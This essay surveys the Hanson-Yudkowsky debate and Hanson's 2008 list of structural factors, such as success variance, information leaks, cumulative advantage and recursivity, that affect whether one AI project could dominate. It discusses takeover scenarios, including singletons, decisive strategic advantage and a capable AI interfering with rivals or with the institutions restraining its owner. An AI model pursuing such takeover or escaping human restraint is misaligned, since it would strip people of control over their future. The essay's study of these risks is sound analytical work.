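# Structural factors that determine whether a transition to advanced AI goes well

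## The question and the writers who raised it

In writing about advanced AI, structural factors are features of the situation in which people build it, such as how many developers compete, how fast ideas leak from one to another, and whether early success makes later success easier. They don't include the design of any one AI system or the intentions of its makers. People have disagreed for decades about which factors might make a good outcome more or less likely. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, posted an early list of them on his blog in November 2008, during an argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Other writers have added to it since.

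The number of collisions at a road junction depends on how carefully people drive and how well their brakes work. It also depends on whether the town built a roundabout or a blind crossing, which is dangerous whoever is driving. We can likewise ask how structural factors affect the AI transition, the period in which AI goes from a tool people direct to the main source of economic, scientific and military power.

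Several of the terms come from the study of competition. Success variance is how widely competitors differ in performance, and so how far the best is ahead of the rest. Lag measures that lead as the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Cumulative advantage is the tendency of earlier wins to bring resources that make later wins more likely, as when the champions of a football league collect more prize money and spend it on better players. Resource rivalry exists where what one competitor gains another loses, as with a parking space but not a recipe. Lumpiness is the degree to which quality depends on a few large insights rather than many small ones. Opening a combination lock, unlike writing a good dictionary, is lumpy because it depends entirely on knowing the number.

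Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years or decades.

### Two kinds of variance

Success variance is easy to confuse with outcome variance, which is how widely the possible results for the world differ, from very good to catastrophic. Suppose ten firms bring the same untested drug to market in the same week. No firm is ahead, so success variance is low, yet the drug may cure millions of people or poison them. If instead one firm develops a better umbrella ten years before its competitors, success variance is high, but the world is affected very little. High success variance leads to high outcome variance when the winner gains power over everyone else, because the world's future then depends on that winner's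 aims.

The early debate often blurred the worry that one project would dominate with the worry that a powerful AI would be badly built. This was partly because its writers used the word "friendliness" for whether a powerful AI, or the team behind it, acts in humanity's interest. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of posts and comments, includes an example. Hanson had called an innovation "unfriendly" in the sense that it let one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for a mind's final values and behavior. A mind more powerful than any other could be perfectly friendly, he wrote, so long as it did not run around killing people or ordering them about. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. The distinction matters because someone who fears one dominant project should care about the size of its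 lead, while someone who fears a badly built mind has reason to worry even if ten projects finish at the same time.

### From Good to Vinge

The fear that one project might get far ahead of the others grew out of an argument usually credited to the statistician Irving John Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers mostly date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how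 to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good had already described the explosion in a 1959 passage included in Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The timeline also includes a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade. Any nation with a superior machine in charge of its policy would rise quickly to world domination, Cade reasoned, so the other major nations would have to hand over control to machines of their own or submit to those that had. He expected the process to end in a single supreme authority over the whole Earth. His argument depends only on the structure of the competition, since nobody has to want that outcome.

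Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, brought Good's idea to a wider audience at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" cases in their heads, while natural selection tests a solution by whether animals live or die with it. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would, he argued, open a gap between themselves and us as large as the one between us and other animals. Vinge called this break "the Singularity", a point at which existing models of the world stop working.

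Vinge made two remarks about structure. He argued that the economic and military advantage of each advance in automation is so great that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also said that people still have the freedom to set initial conditions, and compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push can matter a great deal and nobody can be sure which push is right.

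In 1998 Hanson collected comments on the essay and added his own, which questioned how fast the runaway would be. He argued that an engineer using each 1% gain in its own intelligence to look for the next would find the work getting harder if it took the easy improvements first. People who picture a runaway this way assume that each further 1% is as easy to find as the last. Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century without accelerating, and that computer tools had made engineers much more capable for decades without making chips improve any faster. Being smarter lowers certain costs once, which raises output once but doesn't necessarily make it grow faster from then on.

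Other contributors wrote more directly about who would win. One thought a few superintelligent machines would still need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, so the pace of change would depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed everybody else. Another argued that gaps between groups would widen if inventions built on one another faster than they spread. The same writer argued that a technology would let its first owner dominate the world only if no other technology could stop it and the owner was far enough ahead to block rivals, able to detect them, and willing to act even against desperate opponents. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions, because the United States could not stop other countries from building them.

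Yudkowsky, who also contributed, held nearly the opposite view from Hanson at the time. He thought the last stage might take a fraction of a second, owned T-shirts that gave 2005 as a target date, and expected superintelligent minds to work out for themselves what is good. He advised against giving an AI any arbitrary goals. By 2008 he still expected a fast takeoff but was no longer confident that such minds would work out what is good, and his work centered on a machine's final values.

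### Singletons and growth modes

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the name "singleton" to the end state that Cade had described. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would count, and a moral code that everyone followed and enforced might too. Bostrom (1998) had stressed in an earlier mailing-list message that a singleton could contain a great many independent minds and need not have only one.

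Bostrom listed a technological breakthrough as one route to a singleton. An agency with a decisive lead in AI, or in the molecular-scale manufacturing that many of these writers also expected, could use that lead to stop others from catching up. Later writers call a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, by one route or another.

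Hanson was meanwhile looking at economic history. A message of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, announced that the world economy seemed to have passed through a sequence of exponential growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. The full paper, Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of estimated world output. The simplest version of the model adds exponentials together:

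Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Here Y is world output at time t, each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each A sets how large that mode was at the start. A mode with a short doubling time can start too small to notice in the total and still grow to be nearly all of it. An alternative version used three modes (hunting, farming and industry), with a parameter for how easily one kind of output substitutes for another. In that fit, farming replaced hunting while industry complemented farming, so the industrial revolution was the smoother change. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" another mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days.

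In June 2008 Hanson presented the projection to general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He argued that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas and speeds up because a larger economy can explore more ideas, so its direction in any era depends on which effect is stronger. According to the passage quoted by Econlib (2008), a new transition like the last two would speed growth up by a factor of 60 to 250, and an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. (The two ranges don't quite agree, since dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and about three weeks.) Elsewhere Hanson started the series earlier and counted four breaks: animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago.

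The speedup factor is based on only two transitions. The data for the distant past are based on population estimates, which the economist Brad De Long had joined to ordinary output figures, as the May 2000 version of Hanson's paper explains. The projection has also changed over time. In June 1998, Hanson gave the next doubling time as between one month and four years. *A note on historical economic growth*, a later essay on the blog Cold Takes, questions the pattern itself. It accepts that growth since the industrial revolution has been by far the fastest, but observes that continuous acceleration could have produced this just as a new growth mode could. If growth did accelerate continuously, there is no reason to expect the next change to be a jump of a particular size.

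### Where the two men started

By the autumn of 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were writing on the same blog, and on 18 November Hanson described where he thought they stood in a post called "Setting the Stage". He thought they agreed on a good deal. Both expected machine intelligence to bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, and thought it would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. They also agreed that long-run trends were only suggestive of the future, and that some people should be working out how to make such machines friendly.

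They also saw the same two routes to it. Programmers might write an AI by hand, from a few big insights and many little ones, or engineers might copy a human brain in software, which Hanson called emulation. The language models of the 2020s fit neither description well, since developers train them on large bodies of text. Hanson expected emulation first, in about two to six decades, and thought Yudkowsky favored hand-coding. He called this a modest disagreement. They disagreed more about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at under 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

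That second figure is Hanson's interpretation of his opponent's view. The event is also narrower than a fast takeoff, because it requires a single machine, built in a particular way, to emerge without warning. A world in which thousands of AI systems transformed the economy within a month would not count. Hanson could therefore predict an economy that doubles every week or two and still give a single sudden winner almost no chance.

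### The quarrel over method

Hanson attributed their disagreement to the different abstractions they used. His came from the study of economic growth, and he said thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on many different systems. Yudkowsky used his own, which few others had adopted, so Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show how they led to a single, suddenly superpowerful AI.

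In "The Weak Inside View", posted the same day, Yudkowsky defends his method by sorting problems according to how they can be predicted. If every part of a problem is precisely predictable, one can calculate a result never seen before, as engineers did for the first moon rocket. If the problem resembles many earlier ones, and people are habitually too optimistic about it, one does better to take the outside view and ask how the earlier cases turned out. But for something new, where the underlying causes have changed, people will only argue about which earlier cases are similar. He argues that one can then only think through the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

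Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers, thinking at the speed of human neurons, produced that trend. If better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, the old curve would no longer describe what was producing the progress. Yudkowsky was willing to say that progress should speed up, but not by how much, or that the new curve would be exponential. He then asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue, and Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half.

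A day later, in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson rejected the choice between surface resemblance and deep causes. An abstraction keeps some details and drops others, and a good one keeps those that matter for its purpose. A hammer's length and conductivity are enough to judge whether it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm, and its color and texture are enough to judge how it would look on a wall. The creation of machine minds would differ in its details from everything before it, but might still resemble farming and industry in the respects that govern growth.

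Yudkowsky replied that somebody has to decide which respects those are. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because one knows what it does to nerves and muscles, and the second prediction doesn't depend on any earlier poisoning. He thought that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the one word "singularity" came very close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. He would compare such an AI only to the first molecule that copied itself, which nobody could have predicted from earlier trends. Hanson understood Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speedup caused by a new feedback channel, and answered that this was just the sort of thing growth economists had the tools to study.

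Yudkowsky seems right that a series with so few members can't settle what belongs in it, and Hanson conceded much of the point in the odds he gave. But neither method yields the number in dispute. A view that supports only "things should speed up" is too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 10%. Hanson's growth record describes only the output of the whole world, so the curve would look the same whether an economy that doubles every two weeks belonged to one firm or to a million. To get from the curve to his figure of under 1%, Hanson needed an account of what determines how gains are divided among competitors, and he had posted the beginnings of one two days before "Setting the Stage".

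## Hanson's 2008 list and how each factor works

In "Fund UberTool?", posted on 12 November 2008, Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were investors considering a business plan from UberTool, a company that makes tools to help people improve other tools. In Hanson's terms, one kind of tool "aids" another if people use it when improving the other. Tools can also aid each other in a circle. A more accurate lathe cuts better screws, for example, and better screws make a more accurate lathe. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, the whole set can improve very quickly. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He thought most such storms soon end, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

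UberTool plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will wait to expand until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of owning most of the economy would be worth some money, so Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had such a chance.

Several readers took the part seriously. One wanted a working prototype, a patent study and a specific target market, and said the plan was a joke without a prototype. Another objected that storms of this kind had always depended on the outside world for funding and feedback. Yudkowsky, in a reply that he and Hanson reprinted with the post, said that the invention would have to be in the same class as animal brains or human brains, and that even one as important as farming would fall short. He also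 said he would be suspicious if the company talked about return on investment, because he wouldn't expect that from people who believed in an UberTool.

### Engelbart's head start

The next day Hanson gave a real example, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart had argued that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. He then led a team that built many of them, and in San Francisco in 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart knew what such tools would look like long before most people did, and his team used its tools to make better ones. Hanson reasoned that if a head start on a new technology lets a small group displace everyone else, Engelbart's team should have had a decent chance of doing so.

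Engelbart's project displaced hardly anyone. Hanson wrote in *Friendly Teams* on 15 November that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern tools. An effective tool usually needs thousands of small insights in addition to a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. The mouse is a single idea, but an office that uses mice also needs clear menus, working printers, and someone who can fix problems with files. Hanson then asked why anyone should find it reasonable that a small team of AI minds would improve itself and take over the world if the UberTool plan was not reasonable.

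Engelbart is an imperfect test of the UberTool plan, which depends on secrecy. He showed his tools to a thousand people and never proposed to take over anything. One reader argued that the tools had done what he promised, because nobody could now design a computer chip without the computers and networks that followed from that work. If so, the burst of mutual improvement happened without anyone owning it, and the case is better evidence about how gains spread than about whether tools can improve one another. A narrower version of Hanson's point still holds, because Engelbart's team had its tools before anyone else did, and they don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools.

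Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two occasions when a takeover of the world had succeeded. His other posts suggest he meant the first self-copying molecule and the human brain, and he ruled out farming and industry. Hanson referred him to a June post on what makes such transitions unequal. On 16 November, Hanson published the list under the title "Friendliness Factors".

### The method

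Hanson's post opens with several firms competing to make the next generation of a lawnmower or a cell phone. He asks how much better the best firm's product will be, relative to its cost, than the average, the second best and the worst. The wider the spread, the more each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last. He then applies the same reasoning to any "really big innovation". Someone who fears that one competitor will dominate everyone after AI arrives should ask how far AI development shares the features that widen the spread among lawnmowers.

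Hanson would defend this kind of abstraction two days later. No competition to build superhuman AI has finished yet, but people have watched thousands of competitions between manufacturers. If lawnmower makers with unequal budgets produce unequal lawnmowers, a reasonable starting assumption is that AI developers with unequal budgets will produce unequal AI.

### Resources and the number of competitors

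Hanson's first entry is "Resource Variance", meaning that firms that differ more in money, staff or equipment will differ more in performance. "Cumulative Advantage" makes resources more unequal over time, because winning one round helps a firm win the next. "Grab It First" applies when a resource is worth much more than what it takes to seize and defend it, like the only good harbor on an unclaimed coast, so whoever gets there first gains a further advantage. All three factors raise success variance.

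The effect of "Competitor Count" is less simple. With more competitors, Hanson wrote, the best exceeds the second best by less but exceeds the average by more. He gave no numbers, but we can supply some. Suppose each firm's quality is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With two firms, the better one will on average be 1/√π, or 0.56, standard deviations above the mean, and the worse one will be the same distance below it. The expected gap between them is therefore 2/√π, or about 1.13. For larger numbers one has to compute the expected values of the highest and second-highest draws, which give these results in standard deviations:

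| Competitors | Best minus second best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 2.51 |

As the number of firms grows, the leader tends to be further ahead of the average firm but closer to its nearest rival, because each extra firm adds a chance of an extreme result and a chance of another result close behind it. Similarly, the tallest person in a full stadium is much taller than average, but probably only slightly taller than the next tallest. If one standard deviation is worth six months of progress, going from two firms to ten raises the leader's expected lead over the average firm from about three months to about nine, and cuts its expected lead over its nearest rival from nearly seven months to a little over three.

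Whether adding competitors improves safety therefore depends on who is supposed to restrain the leader. A strong runner-up can do this better when there are more competitors, but a coalition of ordinary competitors would be further behind the leader.

The result also depends on the assumption that quality follows a bell curve. If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which very high values are more common, the expected gap between the top two is one standard deviation however many firms compete. With a still heavier tail, the gap grows as firms join. For example, under a power law in which the chance of exceeding a given quality is inversely proportional to the cube of that quality, the expected gap rises from 0.60 times the lowest possible quality with two firms to 0.98 times with ten. Book sales look more like this than like a bell curve, so the best-selling novel in a large country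 may outsell the runner-up by more than the best-selling novel in a small country does. Hanson's statement about the second best is therefore true only of some competitions, and he didn't say what distribution he had in mind.

### Effort and lumpy design

The next entry is "Competitor Effort." Competitors' scores vary more the longer they work before being scored, or the more resources they spend. Marathon runners, for example, finish minutes apart, compared with fractions of a second for sprinters. If one firm improves its product by 10% a year and another by 12%, the faster firm will be about 9% ahead after five years and 43% ahead after twenty.

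This works when the firms differ in some lasting way. Gaps due to luck grow more slowly, because good and bad months partly cancel out. If all firms make the same average progress and differ only in monthly luck, the spread between them grows with the square root of time. After four times as long, they will be twice as far apart but will have made four times as much progress, so the gap will be half as large relative to their progress. A long competition thus makes a runaway leader more likely mainly if the leader is reliably better, or if its early luck speeds up its later progress.

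"Lumpy Design" raises variance because luck averages out less over a few crucial choices than over many small ones. Suppose a product can score up to 100 points, and a designer gets each choice right half the time. If there are 100 choices worth one point each, the average score will be 50 and about seven firms in ten will score between 45 and 55. If there are four choices worth 25 points each, the average will still be 50, but one firm in 16 will get everything right and one in 16 will get everything wrong. The standard deviation rises from five points to 25.

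Hanson's reading of Engelbart is an argument about this factor. If useful tools need thousands of small insights, they are much more like the product with 100 choices, and a team with two or three brilliant ideas will not get far ahead.

### Sharing and barriers to it

The next three entries reduce variance. "Interdependence" does so when firms need inputs from each other, because some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. For example, a phone maker that buys its screens from a rival pays that rival more when its phones sell well. "Info Leaks" let competitors learn about each other's efforts and copy the best. "Shared Standards" make those leaks more useful, since a stolen engine drawing helps a factory more if it uses the same screws, fuel and units as the factory that drew it.

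The calculation for competitor count depends on the firms' results being independent, but leaks make them correlated. Suppose shared knowledge comes to account for three-quarters of the variance in the firms' quality, while the total variance stays the same. Every gap in the table then shrinks by half. Ten firms that learn from one another will be much closer in quality than ten firms that work in isolation, even if the isolated firms have equal budgets.

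"Legal Barriers" may prevent competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs, so they tend to raise variance. One reader pointed to a drug patent, which keeps its owner ahead by holding other firms back without improving the drug. The effect can change over time, because a patent applicant has to publish a description of the invention, and rivals who couldn't have worked it out themselves are free to use it once the patent expires.

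### From quality to success

Most of the remaining entries describe what happens after one firm has made a better product. "Anti-Trust" covers social coordination that stops a few competitors from winning too much. A government that breaks up the leading lawnmower company limits what the leader gets from having the best lawnmower, without making the other companies' lawnmowers better.

"Sharing Deals" covers firms that own large shares in each other, form a cooperative or have the same values. Such firms may mind less if another one wins. Suppose two firms each own 40% of the other, and one earns $100 million while the other earns nothing. If both firms pay out everything they receive, the winner's outside shareholders end up with about $71 million and the loser's with about $29 million. (The loser's shareholders get less than $40 million because the winner gets back 40% of whatever it pays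 the loser.) Hanson noted that such arrangements let firms tolerate more variance but also lead them to share more information, which reduces variance.

"Niche Density" lowers the stakes because competitors that adapt to different niches may all survive. A company that makes large riding mowers and one that makes small electric mowers can both stay in business, because each mower works poorly in the gardens that suit the other.

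"Quality Sensitivity" is about how strongly demand responds to quality. Hanson wrote only that demand may be very sensitive or not very sensitive. To see how much this can matter, suppose customers divide between two firms in proportion to quality raised to some power s:

share of firm A = A^s / (A^s + B^s)

Here A and B are the qualities of the two products. If A is 10% higher than B, the first product gets 52% of the customers when s is 1, 72% when s is 10, and over 99% when s is 50. A reader added that firms have less reason to improve a product when buyers care mostly about a low price, so quality itself would vary less in such a market.

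The last factor is "Network Effects", which lead users to prefer the same product whatever its quality. People choose a messaging app because their friends are on it, so one firm can end up with nearly all the users even if its app is no better than the others. This makes firms' success vary more, even when the quality of their products doesn't vary. A reader described how a dominant design can also have the opposite effect among the firms that build on it. They all understand the design and information passes easily between them, so they can compete with about equal success.

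Hanson's sixteenth entry, in square brackets, asks readers which factors he has missed and promises to extend the list.

### What readers added

Hanson edited the list as promised and told Yudkowsky in a comment that it now included many of Yudkowsky's suggestions, so the fifteen factors are partly Yudkowsky's work. "Anti-Trust" closely resembles what Yudkowsky called trust-busting, and "Sharing Deals" resembles his "Compacts", binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture. "Network Effects" probably came from a reader who was surprised that nobody had mentioned them.

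After Yudkowsky and Hanson settled their disagreement over the word "friendliness", Yudkowsky described the list as a set of factors that help determine "why, how much, what kind of, and how soon" people need to worry about friendliness. He agreed with every factor on this reading, which is broader than Hanson's question about how far the best competitor gets ahead, and then proposed some more.

"Structure Variance" means that competitors' performance varies more when their designs differ more. Ten gasoline lawnmowers will perform more alike than nine gasoline lawnmowers and a goat. Yudkowsky thought this would behave much like variance in resources and might work against shared standards. In 2008 terms, a team copying a human brain in software would learn little from the stolen notes of a team writing an AI by hand. Differences in design can therefore widen the spread in performance both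 by producing different results and by leaving teams with less to copy from each other.

Yudkowsky also added "Recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a new resource for it or changes its own structure. A lawnmower, for example, may cut grass well, but it doesn't design the next lawnmower. Yudkowsky said he focused mostly on these two factors and the self-improvement implied in cumulative advantage, and he thought they explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity. He didn't see that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools, and he suspected that cumulative advantage should be broken into components.

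Yudkowsky also suggested motive as a factor. He argued that competitors are more likely to share information if they have the same values and expect rewards to rise smoothly with performance, and less likely if they think everything depends on reaching the ultimate goal first. He thought this was why Engelbart was more willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values would be to cooperate. He included ambition because competitors who don't want a superior position probably won't get one. His last addition in that comment was reproduction, since a successful competitor might split into a family of different descendants.

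Other readers observed that firms partly choose how much they vary. One said that car manufacturers deliberately avoid variance by measuring each new model against their competitors' and designing it to be as similar as possible. The reader thought this similarity was more than a side effect of information leaking. Another argued that firms typically do the opposite and try to win by finding a niche of their own.

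A firm's position can affect how much variance it wants, but most of the list treats variance as something that happens to firms. The leading car maker has good reason to release another conventional car, while a company close to bankruptcy might try a three-wheeled one, since failure would leave it no worse off. The same market can therefore produce more or less variance as firms' prospects change, even if their resources, the law and the speed at which information leaks stay the same.

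One reader suggested adding the movement of key staff between firms to the list, arguing that skill and experience matter as well as information. Hanson answered that he saw sharing people as a way of sharing information. Treating the two as one factor keeps the list short, but a competitor can copy a document overnight and may need years to acquire an experienced engineer's judgment.

### Why farmers left more survivors than the first cells

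At the end of the post, Hanson wrote that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other form on Earth, but that competitors' success varied much less when farming and industry arrived. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking much more easily, partly because of shared standards, and thought this boded well for the future.

Hanson had collected the figures in June, in a post called *History of Transition Inequality*. A lineage of multicellular organisms that was probably tiny had come to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Early humans went through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone alive now, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. The first farmers gained much less. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seem to have supplied 20% to 50% of the population after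 the change, with the rest coming from locals who had learned farming fast enough to survive.

For industry the advantage seemed smaller still. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's population in 1500 and about 4% in 2008. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half the people now alive descend from the Western Europeans of 1500, and concluded that they had gained less than a factor of 2.5 in descendants. (Dividing a half by 18% gives about 2.8.)

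The day after giving these figures, Hanson offered three possible explanations in *Outside View of Singularity*. The first is that early movers have fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else, if their head start lasts for a fixed share of the economy's doubling time and each doubling contains fewer generations than before. The second is that lineages able to share information can adopt each other's discoveries, whereas without sharing, a useful discovery spreads mainly when its owners displace other people. The third is interdependence. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, with which it was closely connected, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

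Hanson admitted that the explanation from generations was sensitive to changes in generation length. Software makes this a serious problem. If a program can copy itself in ten minutes and the economy doubles every month, more than 4,000 generations fit into each doubling, and the trend that had favored latecomers reverses. He thought the trends toward shared information and interdependence were more robust. A reader of the June post doubted this for information. Farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret because people can see them or take the product apart, the reader wrote, but a program that stays on its owner's server is extremely difficult to reconstruct.

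One weakness of the historical pattern is that it is based on numbers of descendants. One reader of the figures thought power was a better measure, and for this question that seems right. By 1914 European states ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, and having many descendants would have been little compensation to the people under their rule. Hanson acknowledged that the Europeans had gained more in economic output than in descendants. A measure of power might still show that each transition was less unequal than the one before, but his figures can't establish this.

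The origin of life is the most extreme case and the least certain. The absence of any other form of life could mean that ours destroyed its rivals, or that it never had any. Three days after the list appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that failed alternatives to the first self-copying molecule were unlikely, since a universe in which such molecules formed easily should be full of life. If he was right, the origin of life shows how much a first mover can gain in an empty world, but little about what happens to competitors.

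### The advice and its cost

Hanson concluded that people who worry about one competitor dominating the rest should promote whatever reduces variance in success. Based on his list, competitors could publish more of their work, adopt common standards, buy inputs from each other and own shares in each other's success. Governments could remove laws that block such sharing and stop any one competitor from winning too much.

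Hanson added that someone who cared mainly about how well the winner performs would want more variance. If the quality of ten competing products is normally distributed, the best is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average. If common standards halve the standard deviation without changing the average, they halve the leader's expected margin over the runner-up, but they also leave the best product only 0.77 original standard deviations above the average. That is a serious loss if the product is a cancer drug. Firms that copy the best product raise the average, which can offset some of the loss, but a standard that locks every firm into the same mediocre design does not.

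One reader rejected the advice altogether, arguing that the danger was irreversible damage from powerful technology, which could happen under a single winner or in an economy of competitors. This reader thought reducing success variance would contribute very little to safety and might not even help. The objection is fair against anyone who treats the list as a complete guide to safe AI, but Hanson addressed his advice only to people who feared domination by one competitor.

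### How well the method holds up

Hanson began by asking what makes products vary in quality but ended by giving advice about who dominates. His list mixes factors that affect how good the products are, such as lumpy design, with factors that affect how much the maker of the best one gains, such as antitrust law. The table measures gaps in quality, but predicting domination also requires a rule for converting those gaps into power, such as the formula for market share. Depending on the rule, a gap of half a standard deviation might leave a firm with slightly more customers or with all of them.

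Several factors also overlap. Shared standards reduce variance largely by making information leaks more useful, and legal barriers increase variance by blocking standards, information and inputs. Grabbing a resource first can be a form of cumulative advantage, which works by making resources more unequal. A tally of factors for and against a dominant winner would therefore count much the same thing several times. Drawing the factors as a chain of causes would be more accurate than listing them as separate items.

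The factors also have no weights. Suppose one AI project has a secret, lumpy design and its rivals have ten times its budget. Secrecy, lumpiness and unequal funding all favor a wide spread, but the first two help the project while the funding helps its rivals, so the effects may cancel out. The list gives no way to calculate the result. Hanson comments on relative importance only once, when he says that leakier information was the main reason farming and industry were less unequal, and he bases that on a handful of transitions. He could use the list to explain why a sudden single winner seemed unlikely to him, but he could not use it to calculate a probability of under 1%.

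The comparison with consumer products is also weak because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a lawnmower, might be able to interfere with rival projects or with the institutions that are supposed to restrain its owner. A company can't use even an excellent lawnmower to stop its rivals from making their own. Courts, police and customers remain outside that competition, and rivals nearly always get another chance to compete. One reader added that a winner's ability to turn success into more resources depends on particular institutions and varies a great deal even today, and that internet firms at the time captured very little of the value they created.

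Yudkowsky's general complaint, posted on 8 December in "True Sources of Disagreement", was that Hanson's analyses were full of "little black boxes", agents that resembled humans except that they were more numerous and cheaper to make. Nobody in these models made the minds inside the boxes faster, larger or better designed. He argued that such changes were not interchangeable with adding more agents. Four chimpanzees do not equal one human, even though a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of ours. Similarly, ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years.

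The complaint applies to the entries on resources and effort. Hanson could treat money, staff and time as roughly interchangeable because a lawnmower company looking for better engineers has to hire from the same population as everyone else. If an AI developer can redesign its engineers, a small difference in spending might produce a large difference in ability. It might also produce almost none. Chimpanzees and humans are only one comparison, and nobody knows how design affects ability in other minds.

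Hanson replied that any model of minds usable for forecasting world trends has to leave out detail. He pointed out that companies such as Intel already trade off a worker's speed against salary and experience, so a model based only on speed would omit a great deal. He added that people usually complained that economists left too much human detail out of their models, and asked Yudkowsky what excess human detail he thought they had left in.

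## Feedback that makes the next win easier

Yudkowsky relied mostly on recursive self-improvement and cumulative advantage, and Hanson doubted that they gave AI developers anything that human teams with good tools lacked. Cumulative advantage is a feedback loop that runs through the market. An AI developer with the best model attracts customers and investors, learns from how people use the model, and spends the income on more computing power for the next one. A regulator or a cheaper rival can weaken this loop. Recursive self-improvement is a separate loop that doesn't need a market, because the AI itself does the research, so a developer could run it in private without selling anything. Either loop might therefore give a developer a lead without the other.

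### Yudkowsky's case in 2008

Yudkowsky argued for the power of recursion in a series of posts that began on 24 November 2008 with *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. That post describes several ways steady effort can produce a sudden jump. In a cascade, one improvement opens the way to a different one. For example, farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts and so to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input again in a repeatable way.

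His example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of further splits each split causes. Fermi raised k by stacking layers of uranium and graphite and then pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. Each time he pulled the rod a little further, the radiation rose and then leveled off. When k reached 1.0006, the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes until he shut the reactor down.

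The difference between a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006 is small, but it compounds. After 10,000 rounds of splitting, one split leads to an average of about 400 splits in the latest round if k is 1.0006, and 0.0025 if k is 0.9994. Anyone who didn't understand neutrons and had watched the first 56 layers go on would have expected little from the 57th.

Yudkowsky called the analogy with AI inexact because a program can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to invent a new one each time. He thought one could still ask how many further improvements the average improvement sets off.

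One reader objected that Hanson had never denied that cycles can cause jumps. The reader added that Fermi knew where the jump would come because he had a tested model, and that in this debate Hanson was the one with a model. Another reader answered that Fermi's model made precise predictions he could check, while Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events, though Yudkowsky hadn't produced any numbers either. The reactor shows that a loop can have a sharp threshold, but we can't infer from it which side of the threshold AI research is on.

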